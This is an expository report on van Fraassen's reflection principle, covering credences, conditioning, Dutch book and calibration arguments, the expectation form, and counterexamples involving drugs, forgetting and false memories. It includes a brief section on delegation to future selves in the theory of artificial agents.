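# Trusting one's future credences: the reflection principle and delegation to a future self

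## Credences, updating and what it means to trust a later self

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed the reflection principle, a rule about how a person's present opinions should fit with the opinions they expect to hold later. On his view, someone who supposes that they will be 80 percent confident of a proposition tomorrow should, on that supposition, be 80 percent confident of it today. The present self defers to the later self as an expert.

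The principle has met many objections, and Spohn (2023) writes that it is now well known to hold only under restrictions. Much of the literature is about what those restrictions are. A related literature, partly by people who study artificial agents, is about when an agent that expects to learn and think more should leave its decisions to its later self. Both depend on a little probability theory.

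### Credences and how they change

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain tomorrow is fairly confident, but not certain, that it will rain. Most philosophers who work with credences accept two norms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out. The first is that a person's credences at any one time should obey the axioms of probability. No credence is negative, credences in a full set of mutually exclusive possibilities sum to 1, and the credence in a proposition is the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true. So a person who has a credence of 1/6 in each face of a die must have a credence of 1/2 in "the roll is even".

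The other norm concerns change, and it needs the idea of a conditional credence: the credence someone has in A on the supposition that B is true. The usual formula, which applies whenever P(B) is above zero, is

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Suppose the die has landed on a number above three. Of the three remaining faces, four and six are even, so the conditional credence in "even" is (2/6) / (3/6) = 2/3. The person has only supposed that the number is above three, and nobody has looked at the die yet.

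Conditioning is the rule that when a person learns something, their new credences should equal their old credences conditional on what they learned. The person sets their credence in every possibility the evidence rules out to zero, then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1. If the person learns that a die roll is above three, their credences in one, two and three fall to zero, and their credences in four, five and six double from 1/6 to 1/3. Their credence in "even" is now 2/3, the same as their earlier credence in "even" conditional on a roll above three. Someone who was twice as confident in one surviving possibility as in another stays twice as confident.

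An expected value is an average of the values a quantity might take, weighted by their probabilities. A ticket that pays $12 if the die lands on six, and nothing otherwise, has an expected value of $2. The quantity can also be a credence, including one's own later credence. In *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, Zollman and Dorst (2024) describe an agent with a credence of 0.5 in some event F. She expects that her credence in another event, E, will be 0.6 if she learns that F is true and 0.2 if she learns that F is false. Her expected later credence in E is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4.

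An evidence partition is a set of propositions, exactly one of which must be true, where the agent will learn which one it is. "Even" and "odd" form an evidence partition for someone who is about to be told truthfully whether a die landed even or odd. "Even" and "above three" do not form one, because a four fits both descriptions and a one fits neither.

### A medical test, worked through

A patient has a credence of 0.10 that she has a disease. She is about to take a test that comes out positive for 90 percent of people with the disease and 10 percent of people without it. She will learn the result and condition on it.

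Of 1,000 patients like her, about 100 have the disease, and 90 of those test positive. Of the 900 who do not have it, another 90 test positive. Half of the 180 positive results therefore come from people who are ill, so a positive result would raise her credence to 0.5. Of the 820 negative results, 10 come from people who are ill, so a negative result would lower her credence to 10/820, or about 0.012.

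| Result | Probability of the result | Her later credence in the disease | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.18 | 90/180 = 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Negative | 0.82 | 10/820 ≈ 0.012 | 0.01 |
| Expected later credence | | | 0.10 |

The average of her two possible later credences, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly her current credence of 0.10. She is certain that her credence will change, to either 0.5 or 0.012, but she cannot expect it to rise or fall on average, because the large rise is fairly improbable and the smaller fall is likely, so the two offset each other.

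The numbers play no special part in this. Let E₁ to Eₙ be an evidence partition in which every lesson has some positive probability. If the agent learns Eᵢ, her credence in A will become P(A | Eᵢ), and by the formula for conditional credence P(Eᵢ) × P(A | Eᵢ) is just P(A and Eᵢ). Adding up over all the lessons gives

P(E₁)P(A | E₁) + … + P(Eₙ)P(A | Eₙ) = P(A and E₁) + … + P(A and Eₙ) = P(A)

The last step uses the law of total probability. Exactly one of the lessons is true, so the pieces "A and E₁", "A and E₂" and so on cover every way A could be true, without overlap. *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, which examines van Fraassen's use of this argument, likewise traces the weighted-sum formula to the assumption that the agent obtains exactly one piece of evidence in each state of the world.

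Statisticians know the result too, and *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) gives an intuitive reason for it. Someone who has specified the rival hypotheses and their probabilities has also fixed how probable each possible observation is. Thinking about observations not yet made therefore adds no information, so the probabilities should not change.

The averaging fails when the lessons don't form a partition. Zollman and Dorst give a case with a fair coin. If it lands heads, the agent will learn this and raise her credence in heads to 1. If it lands tails, she will fail to update and stay at 0.5. Her expected later credence in heads is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, although her present credence is 0.5. The lessons don't form a partition because the empty lesson she gets after tails is compatible with heads as well as tails. If she noticed that she had learned nothing and took this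 to mean tails, her credence in heads would drop to 0 in that case, and the average would be 0.5 again.

### What the agent trusts

The patient trusts a way of forming opinions. She relies on getting a true report of one of the results she has allowed for, and on her later self conditioning on it. Her trust does not require the later credence to be nearer the truth in every case. Of the 900 patients without the disease, 90 test positive, and conditioning raises their credence that they have it from 0.10 to 0.5. Her current calculation already includes the risk of being one of them.

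A current credence that equals the average of the possible later credences, weighted by their probability, is also a rather weak sign of trust. Imagine someone with a credence of 0.5 in A who expects a later credence of either 0.6 or 0.4, with even odds. Suppose this person thinks the later self will read the evidence backwards, so that A has a probability of 0.4 if the later credence is 0.6, and 0.6 if it is 0.4. The average later credence is still 0.5, but this person does not trust the later self. Van Fraassen's principle excludes the case because it applies to each possible later credence separately. *Redesigning quantum theory* (2026) derives the averaging rule from the principle in one line, and states the rule in terms of a gambler, whose fair price for a ticket today should be a weighted average of the prices the gambler might later think fair.

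All of this concerns what a person believes now about her later credences, and does not settle what those later credences should be. *Bayesian Conditioning, the Reflection Principle, and Quantum Decoherence* (2011) states that an agent who violates the principle needs to remove an incoherence, but that the principle does not specify how. The patient's present credence of 0.10 could be wrong, or she could be wrong about what her later self will do with the result.

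### Beliefs and choices

One can trust a later self's beliefs without trusting its choices. Suppose the patient is sure that after a positive result she will have the right credence in the disease. She also expects to be too frightened by then to agree to an operation that she now thinks would be worth having at that credence. Her later credence is a good guide to what to believe, but she may still want to sign the consent form today. Conversely, a tired driver may expect to be wrong in an hour about which way is north, but still expect to get home by following the road signs.

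So a later self with good credences will not necessarily make choices the present self can trust. The later self must also want roughly what the present self wants, and must act on those wants. This matters most when a person leaves a decision open. A patient who waits for a test result before choosing a treatment is delegating the choice, in the ordinary sense of the word, to a later self who will have more information but may also have different fears and wishes.

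Demski and Garrabrant wrote their survey *Embedded Agency* (2019) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of artificial agents. The survey deals with agents that are part of the world they act on and therefore smaller than it. Such an agent cannot hold a complete model of the world, and it may grow far more capable as it learns. Its long-term plans therefore require a kind of trust in its own future "goals and reasoning abilities". Demski and Garrabrant argue that the agent's future self has no privileged status and is one more part of its environment. They see no deep difference between building a successor that shares one's goals and keeping one's own goals the same over time.

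The earlier agent has all the power in one sense, because it decides what the later agent will be like. But the later agent is more intelligent, and may face situations that the earlier one could not even understand. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to royal succession, and to founders who want an organisation to keep to its purpose after they are gone. Their everyday example is driving to a new city, where one plans the route beforehand but relies on one's future self to work out the individual steps.

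Standard Bayesian theory has difficulty describing that reliance because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. If such an agent is sure that its later self will choose rationally, it can work out in advance how that self will respond to anything it might learn. The smaller self in *Embedded Agency* has to judge whether a larger self is working towards its goals without being able to predict what the larger self will do. It also can't simply rely on its own proofs that the larger self reasons well, because of a difficulty in logic known as the Löbian obstacle.

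An agent could try to avoid delegation by deciding everything now. Updateless decision theory partly does this, since it picks the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before receiving its present information. But planning ahead can mean choosing among far more options. With three treatments and ten possible test results, a patient who waits for the result compares three options, while one who plans ahead has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 complete plans to choose from. In an ordinary medical case she could consider the results one at a time, but an updateless agent cannot always do so, because what happens after one observation may depend on what the agent would have done after another. Demski and Garrabrant object that the theory requires the earlier, smaller self to solve this larger problem.

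More recent work looks for conditions under which an agent would be content to leave its later self as it is. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when agents' properties persist over time, or "tile". This is closer to trust in choices than to trust in beliefs, because the properties include how the agent makes decisions.

### Three principles with one name

The phrase "reflection principle" has three easily confused meanings in this literature. Van Fraassen's principle ties a person's present credence in A to their later credence in A. The probabilistic reflection schema requires a probability assignment over sentences to give probability 1 to correct statements about its own values, up to an arbitrarily small error. It belongs to a line of work that MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) made public. In logic, reflection principles express,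 at least in part, that a deductive system is sound (De Coster, *Axiomatic truth theories and reflection principles*, 2021). The soundness schema does this by claiming, for each sentence, that if the theory proves the sentence then the sentence is true.

Even careful authors use overlapping names for different principles. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) introduces van Fraassen's principle as a "probabilistic reflection principle", then sets its time gap to zero to get a principle about one's present probabilities. In this report, "Reflection" with a capital letter refers to van Fraassen's principle.

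### A Dutch book at a single time

Many arguments about Reflection use bets and build on a simpler argument about credences at one moment. That argument assumes that a person's credence in A fixes a fair price for a bet on A. For someone with a credence of 0.6, a ticket that pays $100 if A is true is worth $60. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together lose the agent money whatever happens.

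The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example in which an agent's credence in A is 0.75 and her credence in not-A is 0.30. She will pay $75 for a ticket that returns $100 if A is true, and $30 for one that returns $100 if A is false. Together the tickets cost $105, but exactly one of them will pay out, so she loses $5 whether or not A is true. If she will also sell tickets at her fair prices, she can be made to lose money when her credences sum to less than 1. With a credence of 0.40 in each, she sells the two tickets for a total of $80 and must then pay out $100. When the two credences sum to 1, the pair of tickets costs exactly what it returns, so she can't be made to lose money this way.

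The Dutch book argument goes back to Frank Ramsey's "Truth and Probability", although Ramsey mentioned the danger only in passing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*. The loss counts against the agent's rationality only if the bookie has no evidence that she lacks, since anyone who has seen how a coin landed can win money from someone who has not. Zollman and Dorst therefore require that the agent be in a position to know beforehand that she will lose.

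One well-known objection is that credences do not always determine what a person will pay. Someone who hates the anxiety of gambling may reasonably refuse a cheap ticket on something she is nearly sure of. Another is that a loss of money looks like a practical reason to avoid certain bets, whereas the argument was meant to show a fault in the agent's beliefs. Some defenders, including David Christensen, have tried to restate the argument without the practical element. In such versions, the loss matters as a symptom of the agent's valuing a pair of tickets at $105 when it is certain to return $100.

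Philosophers call this a synchronic Dutch book because both tickets are on sale at the same time. A bookie can also trade with the agent once before she learns something and again afterwards. Her loss is then certain only if she can foresee what her later prices would be in each situation she thinks possible.

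## Van Fraassen's principle and the bets behind it (1983–1984)

A person can lose money over two days without being irrational on either day. *Bayesian Conditioning, the Reflection Principle, and Quantum Decoherence* gives the example of an investor who buys 500 shares at $20 each, changes his mind about the market overnight and sells them for $18 each. He loses $1,000, but he thought each price fair at the time, and selling only cut his losses. The purchase would have been foolish if he had been certain on the first day that he would think $18 fair on the second.

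Van Fraassen introduced Reflection in "Belief and the Will" (1984), with a puzzle about opinions that have this second pattern. Nearly everyone will grant that they may come to believe something false. Suppose a racegoer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that, by the start of a race, she will be certain that a particular horse will win, and that the horse will then lose. A ticket that pays $100 if both things happen is worth $1 to her, so she is willing to buy it for $1. If she never becomes certain that the horse will win, the ticket pays nothing. If she does become certain, she will give the ticket away, because it can pay only if the horse loses, which she is now sure will not happen. She loses $1 in both cases and could have worked this out before buying the ticket, even though all she did was admit that she might become certain of something and be wrong.

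Van Fraassen accepted the argument, and with it the principle that would have protected her. With P₀ for present credences and P₁ for later ones, Reflection is

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r

for every value r to which the person gives some positive probability. The racegoer violates it because, on the supposition that she will later be certain that the horse will win, she is still not certain of it now.

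### The horse race

In van Fraassen's worked example, the later credence is less extreme. Let H be the proposition that the horse wins, and E the proposition that the racegoer's credence in H at the start of the race will be 1/3. Her present credence in E is 0.4, and her present credence in "E is true and the horse loses" is 0.3. Her credence that the horse loses, given E, is therefore 0.3/0.4 = 3/4, so her credence that it wins, given E, is 1/4, whereas Reflection requires 1/3.

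A bookie who knows her credences, but no more about horses than she does, offers her three tickets in the morning, each at a price she thinks is fair.

| Ticket | What it pays | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket against the horse | $1 if E is true and the horse loses | $0.30 |
| Refund ticket | $3/4 if E is false | 0.6 × $3/4 = $0.45 |
| Side ticket | $1/12 if E is true | 0.4 × $1/12 = $1/30 |

The three tickets cost her $47/60, or about 78.3 cents. If E is false, only the refund ticket pays, and she gets 75 cents. If E is true, the side ticket pays her $1/12, and the ticket against the horse will pay $1 if the horse loses. Her credence that it will lose is now 2/3, so she is willing to sell that ticket back to the bookie for $2/3. Together with the $1/12, this again gives her 75 cents. Either way, she has lost $1/30, about 3.3 cents, before the race starts, and she has no bets left on it.

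The ticket against the horse and the refund ticket together form a conditional bet. For 75 cents she gets $1 if E is true and the horse loses, and her money back if E is false. She now considers that price fair because her credence that the horse loses, given E, is 3/4. But if E turns out true, she will value the bet at only $2/3. With these two tickets alone she would therefore lose $3/4 − $2/3 = $1/12 if E is true and break even if it is false. The side ticket spreads this loss over both cases. Because E has a probability of 0.4, she loses 0.4 × $1/12 = $1/30 in each.

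The same recipe works against anyone who violates Reflection. Let E be the proposition that the person's later credence in A will be r, and let x be her present credence that A is false, given E. Her later credence that A is false will be 1 − r. Suppose that x is larger than this by an amount d. The bookie sells her

- a ticket that pays $1 if E is true and A is false, for x × P₀(E);
- a ticket that pays $x if E is false, for x × (1 − P₀(E));
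- a ticket that pays $d if E is true, for d × P₀(E).

She pays x + d × P₀(E) in total and gets back x whatever happens, so she loses d × P₀(E). If x is smaller than 1 − r, the bookie takes d to be the shortfall, buys the $1 and $x tickets from her instead of selling them, and still sells her the $d ticket. She again loses d × P₀(E). The recipe fails only if d is zero, as Reflection requires. In the puzzle about certainty, r is 1 and her later price for the ticket against the horse is zero, so she is sure to lose the whole price she first paid for it.

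This is a Dutch strategy, a betting plan in which the bets the bookie offers later depend on what has happened in between. *Bayesian Conditioning, the Reflection Principle, and Quantum Decoherence* traces such arguments to David Lewis, whose version Paul Teller first reported in 1973. Bets of the same kind can support conditioning when E is a piece of evidence and the agent has a settled plan for responding to it. Van Fraassen let E be a proposition about the agent's own later credence, so the argument needs no assumption about how she arrives at that credence.

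The argument assumes that she will know her own credence at the later time, since otherwise she could not tell that E was true and might not value the ticket at 2/3. It also assumes that she will sell, though she might see the trap and refuse. Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, answers a similar objection with a story about a boy called Pierino, who today values one block at three marbles and knows that in a year he will value one marble at three blocks. He gives up three marbles for a block now, buys the marbles back for nine blocks next year, and ends up eight blocks down. Van Fraassen replies that a boy who refused the second exchange would not think it fair, and so would not be the boy in the story. Later writers disagreed about whether a loss of this kind shows that anything is wrong with a person's present credences.

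### The expectation form, and Goldstein's version

Reflection has a consequence for a person's present credence in A itself. Averaging over all the later credences she thinks possible gives

P₀(A) = Σ r × P₀(P₁(A) = r)

where the sum runs over the possible values of r. This is the expectation form of Reflection, the same averaging rule that the patient's credences obeyed in the medical test. The statistician Michael Goldstein had argued for it in 1983, in a paper called "The Prevision of a Prevision", and Glenn Shafer published a related condition in the same year. Van Fraassen later acknowledged that he had not known of Goldstein's work when he wrote "Belief and the Will", and described it as essentially the same argument for an equivalent principle.

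The two principles are equivalent when the expectation form applies to every quantity a person can bet on, including those that involve her own later credences. They can differ if it applies only to A. The person described earlier who reads evidence backwards satisfies the expectation form for A but violates Reflection. She also violates the expectation form for a ticket that pays $1 if A is true and her later credence in A is 0.6. She gives a later credence of 0.6 a probability of 0.5, and A a probability of only 0.4 in that case, so the ticket is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 cents to her today. Later she will value it at 60 cents if her credence is 0.6 and at nothing otherwise, so its expected later value is 30 cents.

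Goldstein later derived the expectation form without a bookie. *Posterior Belief Assessment* (Williamson and Goldstein 2015) summarises the argument, which starts from Bruno de Finetti's definition of an expectation, or "prevision". Suppose a person must name a number c for an uncertain quantity X, and incurs a penalty equal to the square of the difference between X and c. Her expectation of X is the number she would choose. Goldstein adds the principle of temporal sure preference: if she is sure now that she will later prefer one penalty to another, she should not prefer the other now.

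Let X be tomorrow's rainfall, and suppose she now expects tonight's estimate of X to be 2 mm too low on average. She then expects a smaller penalty from tonight's estimate plus 2 mm than from tonight's estimate alone, because removing an average error of 2 lowers the expected squared error by 4. But she is sure that tonight she will prefer the penalty based on her uncorrected estimate, because her estimate is by definition the number whose penalty she prefers. By temporal sure preference, she should not prefer the corrected number now, so she cannot expect tonight's estimate to be too low or too high on average. Williamson and Goldstein call the principle very weak, because people are seldom sure what they will later prefer. But it assumes that the later preference deserves deference, which someone who doubted tonight's judgement would have no reason to accept.

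### The argument from calibration

Van Fraassen had a second argument for Reflection, from calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 80 percent of the days for which she gives an 80 percent chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. Suppose a person expects her later credences to be calibrated. Then she expects about 80 percent of the propositions to which she will give a credence of 0.8 to be true. On the supposition that A will be one of the propositions she gives 0.8, she should now be 80 percent confident of A, provided she has no information now that sets it apart from the rest. The same reasoning applies to every other credence, which gives Reflection.

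When van Fraassen returned to the subject in 1995, he no longer wanted to rely on Dutch book arguments, which he thought might rest on too simple a theory of decision. He argued instead from the example of a weather forecaster who gives a chance of rain on the evening news and updates it overnight for the morning news, following his own manual. One evening he announces 50 percent. Someone who studies the manual finds that, whatever data come in overnight, the morning figure will be below 20 percent. If this happened on 100 evenings, the evening forecasts would be calibrated only if it rained on about 50 of the following days, and the morning forecasts only if it rained on fewer than 20, so the two sets of forecasts cannot both be good. Van Fraassen adds that the evening forecast should be the best available estimate of the morning one, and that the forecaster's own procedures have made it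 a bad estimate. A professional who knew this could not be content to leave the manual unchanged.

The rule he draws from the example, the General Reflection Principle, looks much weaker than Reflection. It requires only that a person's present opinion lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may come to have. It covers people with vague opinions, such as someone who thinks rain is two to three times as likely as no rain. But if a person's credences are precise and she always knows what they are, Reflection follows from the general principle.

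To see why, take a bet on A that is called off unless her later credence in A is r. If the bet goes ahead, she wins 1 − r if A is true and loses r if A is false. If her later credence is r, the bet will be worth r × (1 − r) − (1 − r) × r to her, which is zero. Otherwise the bet is off and also worth zero. Every later valuation she thinks possible is therefore zero, so her present valuation must be zero to fall within their range. The bet is worth zero to her now only if her present credence in A, given that her later credence will be r, is r.

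In the calibration argument, the 100 evenings show that at least one set of forecasts is bad, but not which. A forecaster who expected to be ill overnight could reasonably trust the evening forecast and attribute the error to the morning one. So the argument supports Reflection only for someone who already expects her later self to be calibrated, and whether she should expect this is a large part of the dispute. The argument also needs a run of similar cases, while Reflection applies even to a single horse in a single race.

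Van Fraassen agrees that forecasts should be informative as well as calibrated. Where it rains on 30 percent of days, anyone can be perfectly calibrated by announcing a 30 percent chance of rain every day. Calibration also doesn't guarantee agreement between forecasts made at different times. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) points out that some statistical procedures can be calibrated on average and still fail Goldstein's requirement that present assessments match the expected value of later ones.

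### Why van Fraassen kept the principle

Reflection seems arrogant. Suppose a friend told the racegoer that by the afternoon he would be certain the horse would win. Even assuming he was right about his future state of mind, she would hardly conclude that the horse was sure to win. Yet the principle requires her to draw that conclusion when the future certainty is her own. Van Fraassen saw this difficulty, and so did his audience before the paper was published. By his account, Brian Skyrms and William Harper presented the core criticisms in 1983, when he first read "Belief and the Will" to a philosophy society in New Jersey. Examples involving drugs, drink and forgetting followed over the next decade.

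Van Fraassen continued to defend Reflection partly because it requires less than the standard theory does. Someone who is certain that she will learn one member of an evidence partition and condition on it already satisfies the principle. He found it remarkable that philosophers had long accepted conditioning as the ideal without raising the objections they now raised against Reflection.

Van Fraassen did not believe that a rational person must always update by conditioning, so he needed another account of what keeps opinions in order over time. An example in *Bayesian Conditioning, the Reflection Principle, and Quantum Decoherence* suggests why one might want one. A physicist measures 4,000 photons, each of which gives a zero or a one. He assumed at the start that the order of the results did not matter, so after roughly 2,000 of each, conditioning tells him to bet at nearly even odds on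 the next. Then he notices that the results match the first 4,000 binary digits of π, and he wants to bet at 99 percent that the next result will match the next digit. According to the paper, this is not incoherent, because coherence restricted only his earlier beliefs about his later credences, and he had not foreseen this change of mind. If he had been sure beforehand that he would respond to such a string with a credence of 0.99 in the next digit, his earlier credence in that digit, conditional on the string, would also have had to be 0.99.

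Van Fraassen's deepest reason is his voluntarism, the view that a person who states a credence is making a commitment, which is closer to a promise than to a report. On the opposing view, descriptivism, "I am 80 percent confident of rain" reports a fact about the speaker's mind, much as "I weigh 70 kilos" reports a fact about her body.

A promise goes wrong if the person who makes it also treats it as evidence about what will happen. Van Fraassen imagines asking someone to marry him and hearing that she fully intends to, and that 78 percent of such intentions lead to marriage when nothing gets in the way. Both statements could be true, but by quoting the statistic she looks at her intention as an outsider would, and that makes it less of an intention. He thinks someone who violates Reflection does something similar with her opinions. She forms them and means to go on managing them properly,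 but also discounts them as the likely product of a process she does not endorse.

He compares this with Moore's paradox, the oddity of saying "It will rain tomorrow, and I do not believe that it will rain tomorrow." The sentence may well be true of the speaker, and her neighbour can believe it of her, but she cannot coherently believe it herself. If Reflection rules out the same kind of incoherence, it need not imply that her later opinions are more reliable than anyone else's.

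Van Fraassen applies the idea to a team of scientists who discover that a dietary deficiency causes belief in materialism. One of them is not a materialist, but learns that his diet will have this deficiency for the next five years. He seems bound to predict that he will change his mind for a bad reason, and so to violate Reflection on strictly scientific grounds. Van Fraassen thinks he should answer that, now he has been warned, he will take care to change his mind only for good reasons. He may come to feel drawn to materialism, but he need not treat the feeling as his considered opinion. People who forecast rain from the ache in their chilblains make a similar correction without much thought when they wait for a stronger ache because the condition has got worse. If the deficiency were strong enough to destroy such control, van Fraassen would say that the scientist no longer had genuine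 opinions on the subject, and that Reflection did not apply.

### Green and Hitchcock on the defence

Green and Hitchcock (1994), in *Reflections on reflection*, set aside whether the betting arguments work and ask how to interpret the principle. They argue that it is less counterintuitive than it seems, and that on a proper interpretation it remains open whether the cases put forward by David Christensen and others refute it. This helps van Fraassen, but they also argue that a descriptivist can make sense of Reflection and that voluntarism is not especially well suited to doing so.

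The comparison with promises does not fully explain Reflection. When the racegoer states a credence today, she may commit herself to that credence. But Reflection concerns credences she has not formed yet, so she would have to commit herself now to standing by whatever she comes to think later, which is much more than people ordinarily promise. Even if she did, it would not be obvious why her present credence, given a later credence of 1/3, should be exactly 1/3. That number follows from the arguments about the bets and the forecaster, but not from the idea of a commitment alone.

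A descriptivist has a more direct route to Reflection. The patient waiting for a medical test can treat her later credence as a fact about herself, like a thermometer reading. Because she trusts the way she will form it, she satisfies Reflection without promising anything. But this reasoning works only for people who expect their later selves to be well informed and competent. Van Fraassen wanted a principle that applies to anyone who has opinions and intends to manage them responsibly, so he needed something like voluntarism.

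### How much self-doubt Reflection allows

A person can follow the principle and still be more modest than the puzzle suggests. Van Fraassen distinguishes her later credence in an event from the event's objective chance, which does not depend on anyone's opinion. Reflection does not require her to think the two will match.

Suppose she considers the possibility that tomorrow morning her credence in rain will be 0.8. She may think it equally likely that she will be overconfident, with the real chance of rain only 0.6, or underconfident, with rain certain. The average of 0.6 and 1 is 0.8, so her present credence in rain, given a later credence of 0.8, is also 0.8, as Reflection requires. Yet on the same supposition she is sure that her later credence will be wrong about the chance. Van Fraassen expresses this with a factor that multiplies the later credence, here 0.75 or 1.25, and notes that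 Reflection requires only that the factor have an expected value of 1. She can therefore expect to be careless or unlucky in the evidence she meets, as long as she does not expect to err in a direction she can already predict.

This freedom disappears at the extremes. If her later credence is 1, the chance cannot be higher, so nothing can balance the possibility that it is lower. A person who satisfies Reflection therefore cannot give any positive probability to becoming certain of something false, and Reflection still forbids the racegoer's modest admission in the original puzzle. But she can make a similar admission. If she expects to be at most 99 percent confident that the horse will win, she can grant that, if she reaches 99 percent, there is a one in a hundred chance that it will lose. She can then admit that she may come to believe something false, provided that belief doesn't require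 certainty.

A very high present credence also limits how far she can expect to change her mind. Van Fraassen supposes that a convincing article has left him 98 percent confident that croissants are healthy, although he knows that he often changes his mind about such things. If he will have a precise credence next year, the expectation form allows at most a 4 percent chance that it will be 0.5 or lower, which is low for someone who changes his mind so often. With any greater chance, the average would fall below 0.98 even if he were certain in every other case. He could lower his present confidence, but he suggests instead that he may have no precise credence by then, only a vague opinion with a lower bound and no upper one. A range that wide can include 0.98. He concedes that this solution is unavailable to anyone who is already certain and thinks that her later opinion may fall definitely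 short of certainty.

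## Cases where the later self should not be trusted (1991–2004)

In 1991 David Christensen and William Talbott each published a case in which someone knows what she may come to think but would be foolish to agree with it in advance. Over the next twelve years other philosophers added cases in which the later self reasons well, yet following Reflection still seems to be a mistake. Van Fraassen wrote his main reply in 1995, before most of these later cases appeared.

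### A drug and a song

Christensen's paper, "Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs", features an imaginary drug called LSQ, which makes people confident that they can fly. Suppose a woman at a party thinks there is an even chance that someone has put LSQ in her drink. Let F be the proposition that she will be able to fly in an hour. Her present credence in F is practically zero, but if the drug is in her drink, her credence in an hour will be 0.99. Reflection then requires

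P₀(F | P₁(F) = 0.99) = 0.99

To comply, she would have to think that if she has taken the drug, she will almost certainly be able to fly. But LSQ changes only what people believe about flying, so this conditional credence should be practically zero as well. The expectation form is no better, because her expected later credence in F is about 0.5, so she would now have to be about 50% confident that she will fly within the hour. Van Fraassen quotes Christensen's verdict that satisfying Reflection in such cases "would be downright stupid".

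The story of Ulysses and the Sirens has the same form. Ulysses knows that the Sirens' singing lures sailors onto the rocks, so he has his crew tie him to the mast before they come within earshot. Van Fraassen reads this as a story about beliefs as well as desires. Ulysses now believes that steering towards the rocks will be disastrous, but expects to believe, while the song lasts, that it will lead to peace and happiness. (Homer tells the episode as if Ulysses had no inner life, so readers must supply these beliefs.) If his credence in disaster is 0.99 today and he is sure it will be 0.01 when he hears the song, Reflection would have him lower it to 0.01 at once, and he would then see no need for the ropes. Instead, he keeps his present opinion and prevents his later self from acting on the other one.

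A bookie could still make money from either of them. If the woman is certain that she has taken LSQ and her present credence in F is 0.01, she will now sell for $1 a ticket that pays $100 if she can fly, and in an hour she will buy it back for $99. It would be sensible for her to leave her purse with a friend so that she can't buy the ticket back. She could also avoid the loss by becoming 99 percent confident of F now, but then she would be willing to pay $99 for tickets on her ability to fly.

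### What two people can lose together

Christensen also tried to explain why a sure loss of this kind need not be a sign of irrationality. A husband and wife might share a bank account but disagree about the chance of rain tomorrow, with his credence at 0.6 and hers at 0.4. A bookie sells him a $60 ticket that pays $100 if it rains, and buys an identical ticket from her for $40. Whether or not it rains, the account loses $20. Yet neither spouse need be irrational, since they may have read different forecasts or weighed the same forecast differently.

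The comparison also applies to van Fraassen's own betting strategy. Suppose the racegoer has the same credences as in the horse race, but E is now the proposition that her husband's credence in the horse will be 1/3 at the start of the race. In the morning she buys the same three tickets. If E is true, the bookie buys the ticket against the horse from her husband, who thinks $2/3 is a fair price for it. The couple lose $1/30 in every case, just as she did alone. So if the bets support Reflection, they equally support a principle requiring her credence in A, given that her husband's credence in A is r, to be r. She may well want to follow that principle if he knows more about horses, but nobody thinks rationality requires every wife to follow it.

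A sure loss shows that two valuations disagree. In the synchronic Dutch book, one person holds both valuations at the same time, so she is at fault. When two people hold them, or one person holds them on different days, the loss shows a fault only if there was already a reason for the valuations to agree. The woman who has taken LSQ has an excellent reason to disagree with her later self.

Van Fraassen could answer that people are responsible for their own later opinions in a way that they are not responsible for a spouse's. Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, takes the opposite view and extends Christensen's comparison. He argues that, for judging rationality, the relationship between two stages of one person is not importantly different from that between two people. He therefore rejects conditioning as a norm along with Reflection, since conditioning also requires a person to fit her credences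 to ones she held at another time.

There is some reason, however, to think that the betting argument for Reflection fails while one for conditioning survives. Van Fraassen's bets assume that the person will be right about her own credences. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) proves that, without assumptions of this kind, someone who obeys the probability axioms and updates by conditioning does not face a sure loss, even if she violates Reflection. Someone who follows any other updating rule still does.

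### Forgetting, and memories that might be false

The drugged woman will think badly. Talbott's example, in "Two Principles of Bayesian Epistemology" (1991), needs only an ordinary memory. He has just had spaghetti for dinner and is practically certain of it. A year from now he will have forgotten this particular meal, and because he eats spaghetti about one night in ten, his credence that he ate it tonight will be 0.1. Reflection requires

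P₀(spaghetti tonight | P₁(spaghetti tonight) = 0.1) = 0.1

Reflection implies that a man should doubt what is on the plate in front of him because he will not remember it next year. His later credence of 0.1 will be a sensible response to the evidence he has by then, but he has no reason to adopt it now, because he already knows everything his later self will know about the meal, and more. Spohn has since proposed a backward-looking companion to Reflection that covers forgetting and other unfavourable changes.

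Frank Arntzenius's "Some Problems for Conditionalization and Reflection" (2003) describes a case in which the later self should not be trusted even if she has forgotten nothing. A traveller is on her way to Shangri-La, and its guardians toss a fair coin to decide her route. If it lands heads, she travels through the mountains, and if it lands tails, she travels by sea. If she comes by sea, the guardians replace her memories of the voyage with false memories of the mountains as she arrives. If she comes through the mountains, she keeps her real memories. She knows all of this in advance.

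The coin lands heads. Her credence in heads was 1/2 before the toss, and it is 1 on the mountain road. Once she is in Shangri-La, she will remember mountains, but she knows that she would remember them whichever way she had come. She therefore cannot use her memories to work out how the coin landed, and Arntzenius concludes that her credence should return to 1/2. She can foresee this with certainty while on the road, so Reflection requires her credence in heads to be 1/2 while she is looking at the mountains.

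Nobody tampers with this traveller's mind. She loses her certainty only because her memories would have been false if the coin had landed the other way. Conditioning can't describe this change, since it never lowers a credence of 1.

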